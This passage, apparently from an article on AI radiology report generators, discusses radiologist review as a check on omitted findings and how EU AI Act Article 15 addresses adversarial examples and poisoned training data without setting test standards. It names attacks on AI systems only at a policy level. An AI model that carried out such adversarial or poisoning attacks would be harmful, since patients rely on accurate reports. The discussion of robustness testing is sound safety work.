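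His final safeguard is the radiologist, who should check AI findings against the original pixels. For a generated report, the radiologist also has to look for findings the report doesn't mention, which means reading the whole scan. That would catch many omissions but use up much of the time the generator was supposed to save.

Carvalhido and colleagues point to the EU AI Act for its attention to safety-critical uses. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data where appropriate. Whether it covers a report generator depends on how the law classifies the product. The article does not specify a perturbation budget, standard attack or pass mark. Suppliers and assessors therefore have to decide whether testing the image encoder is enough or whether testers must attack the system and read the reports it writes.
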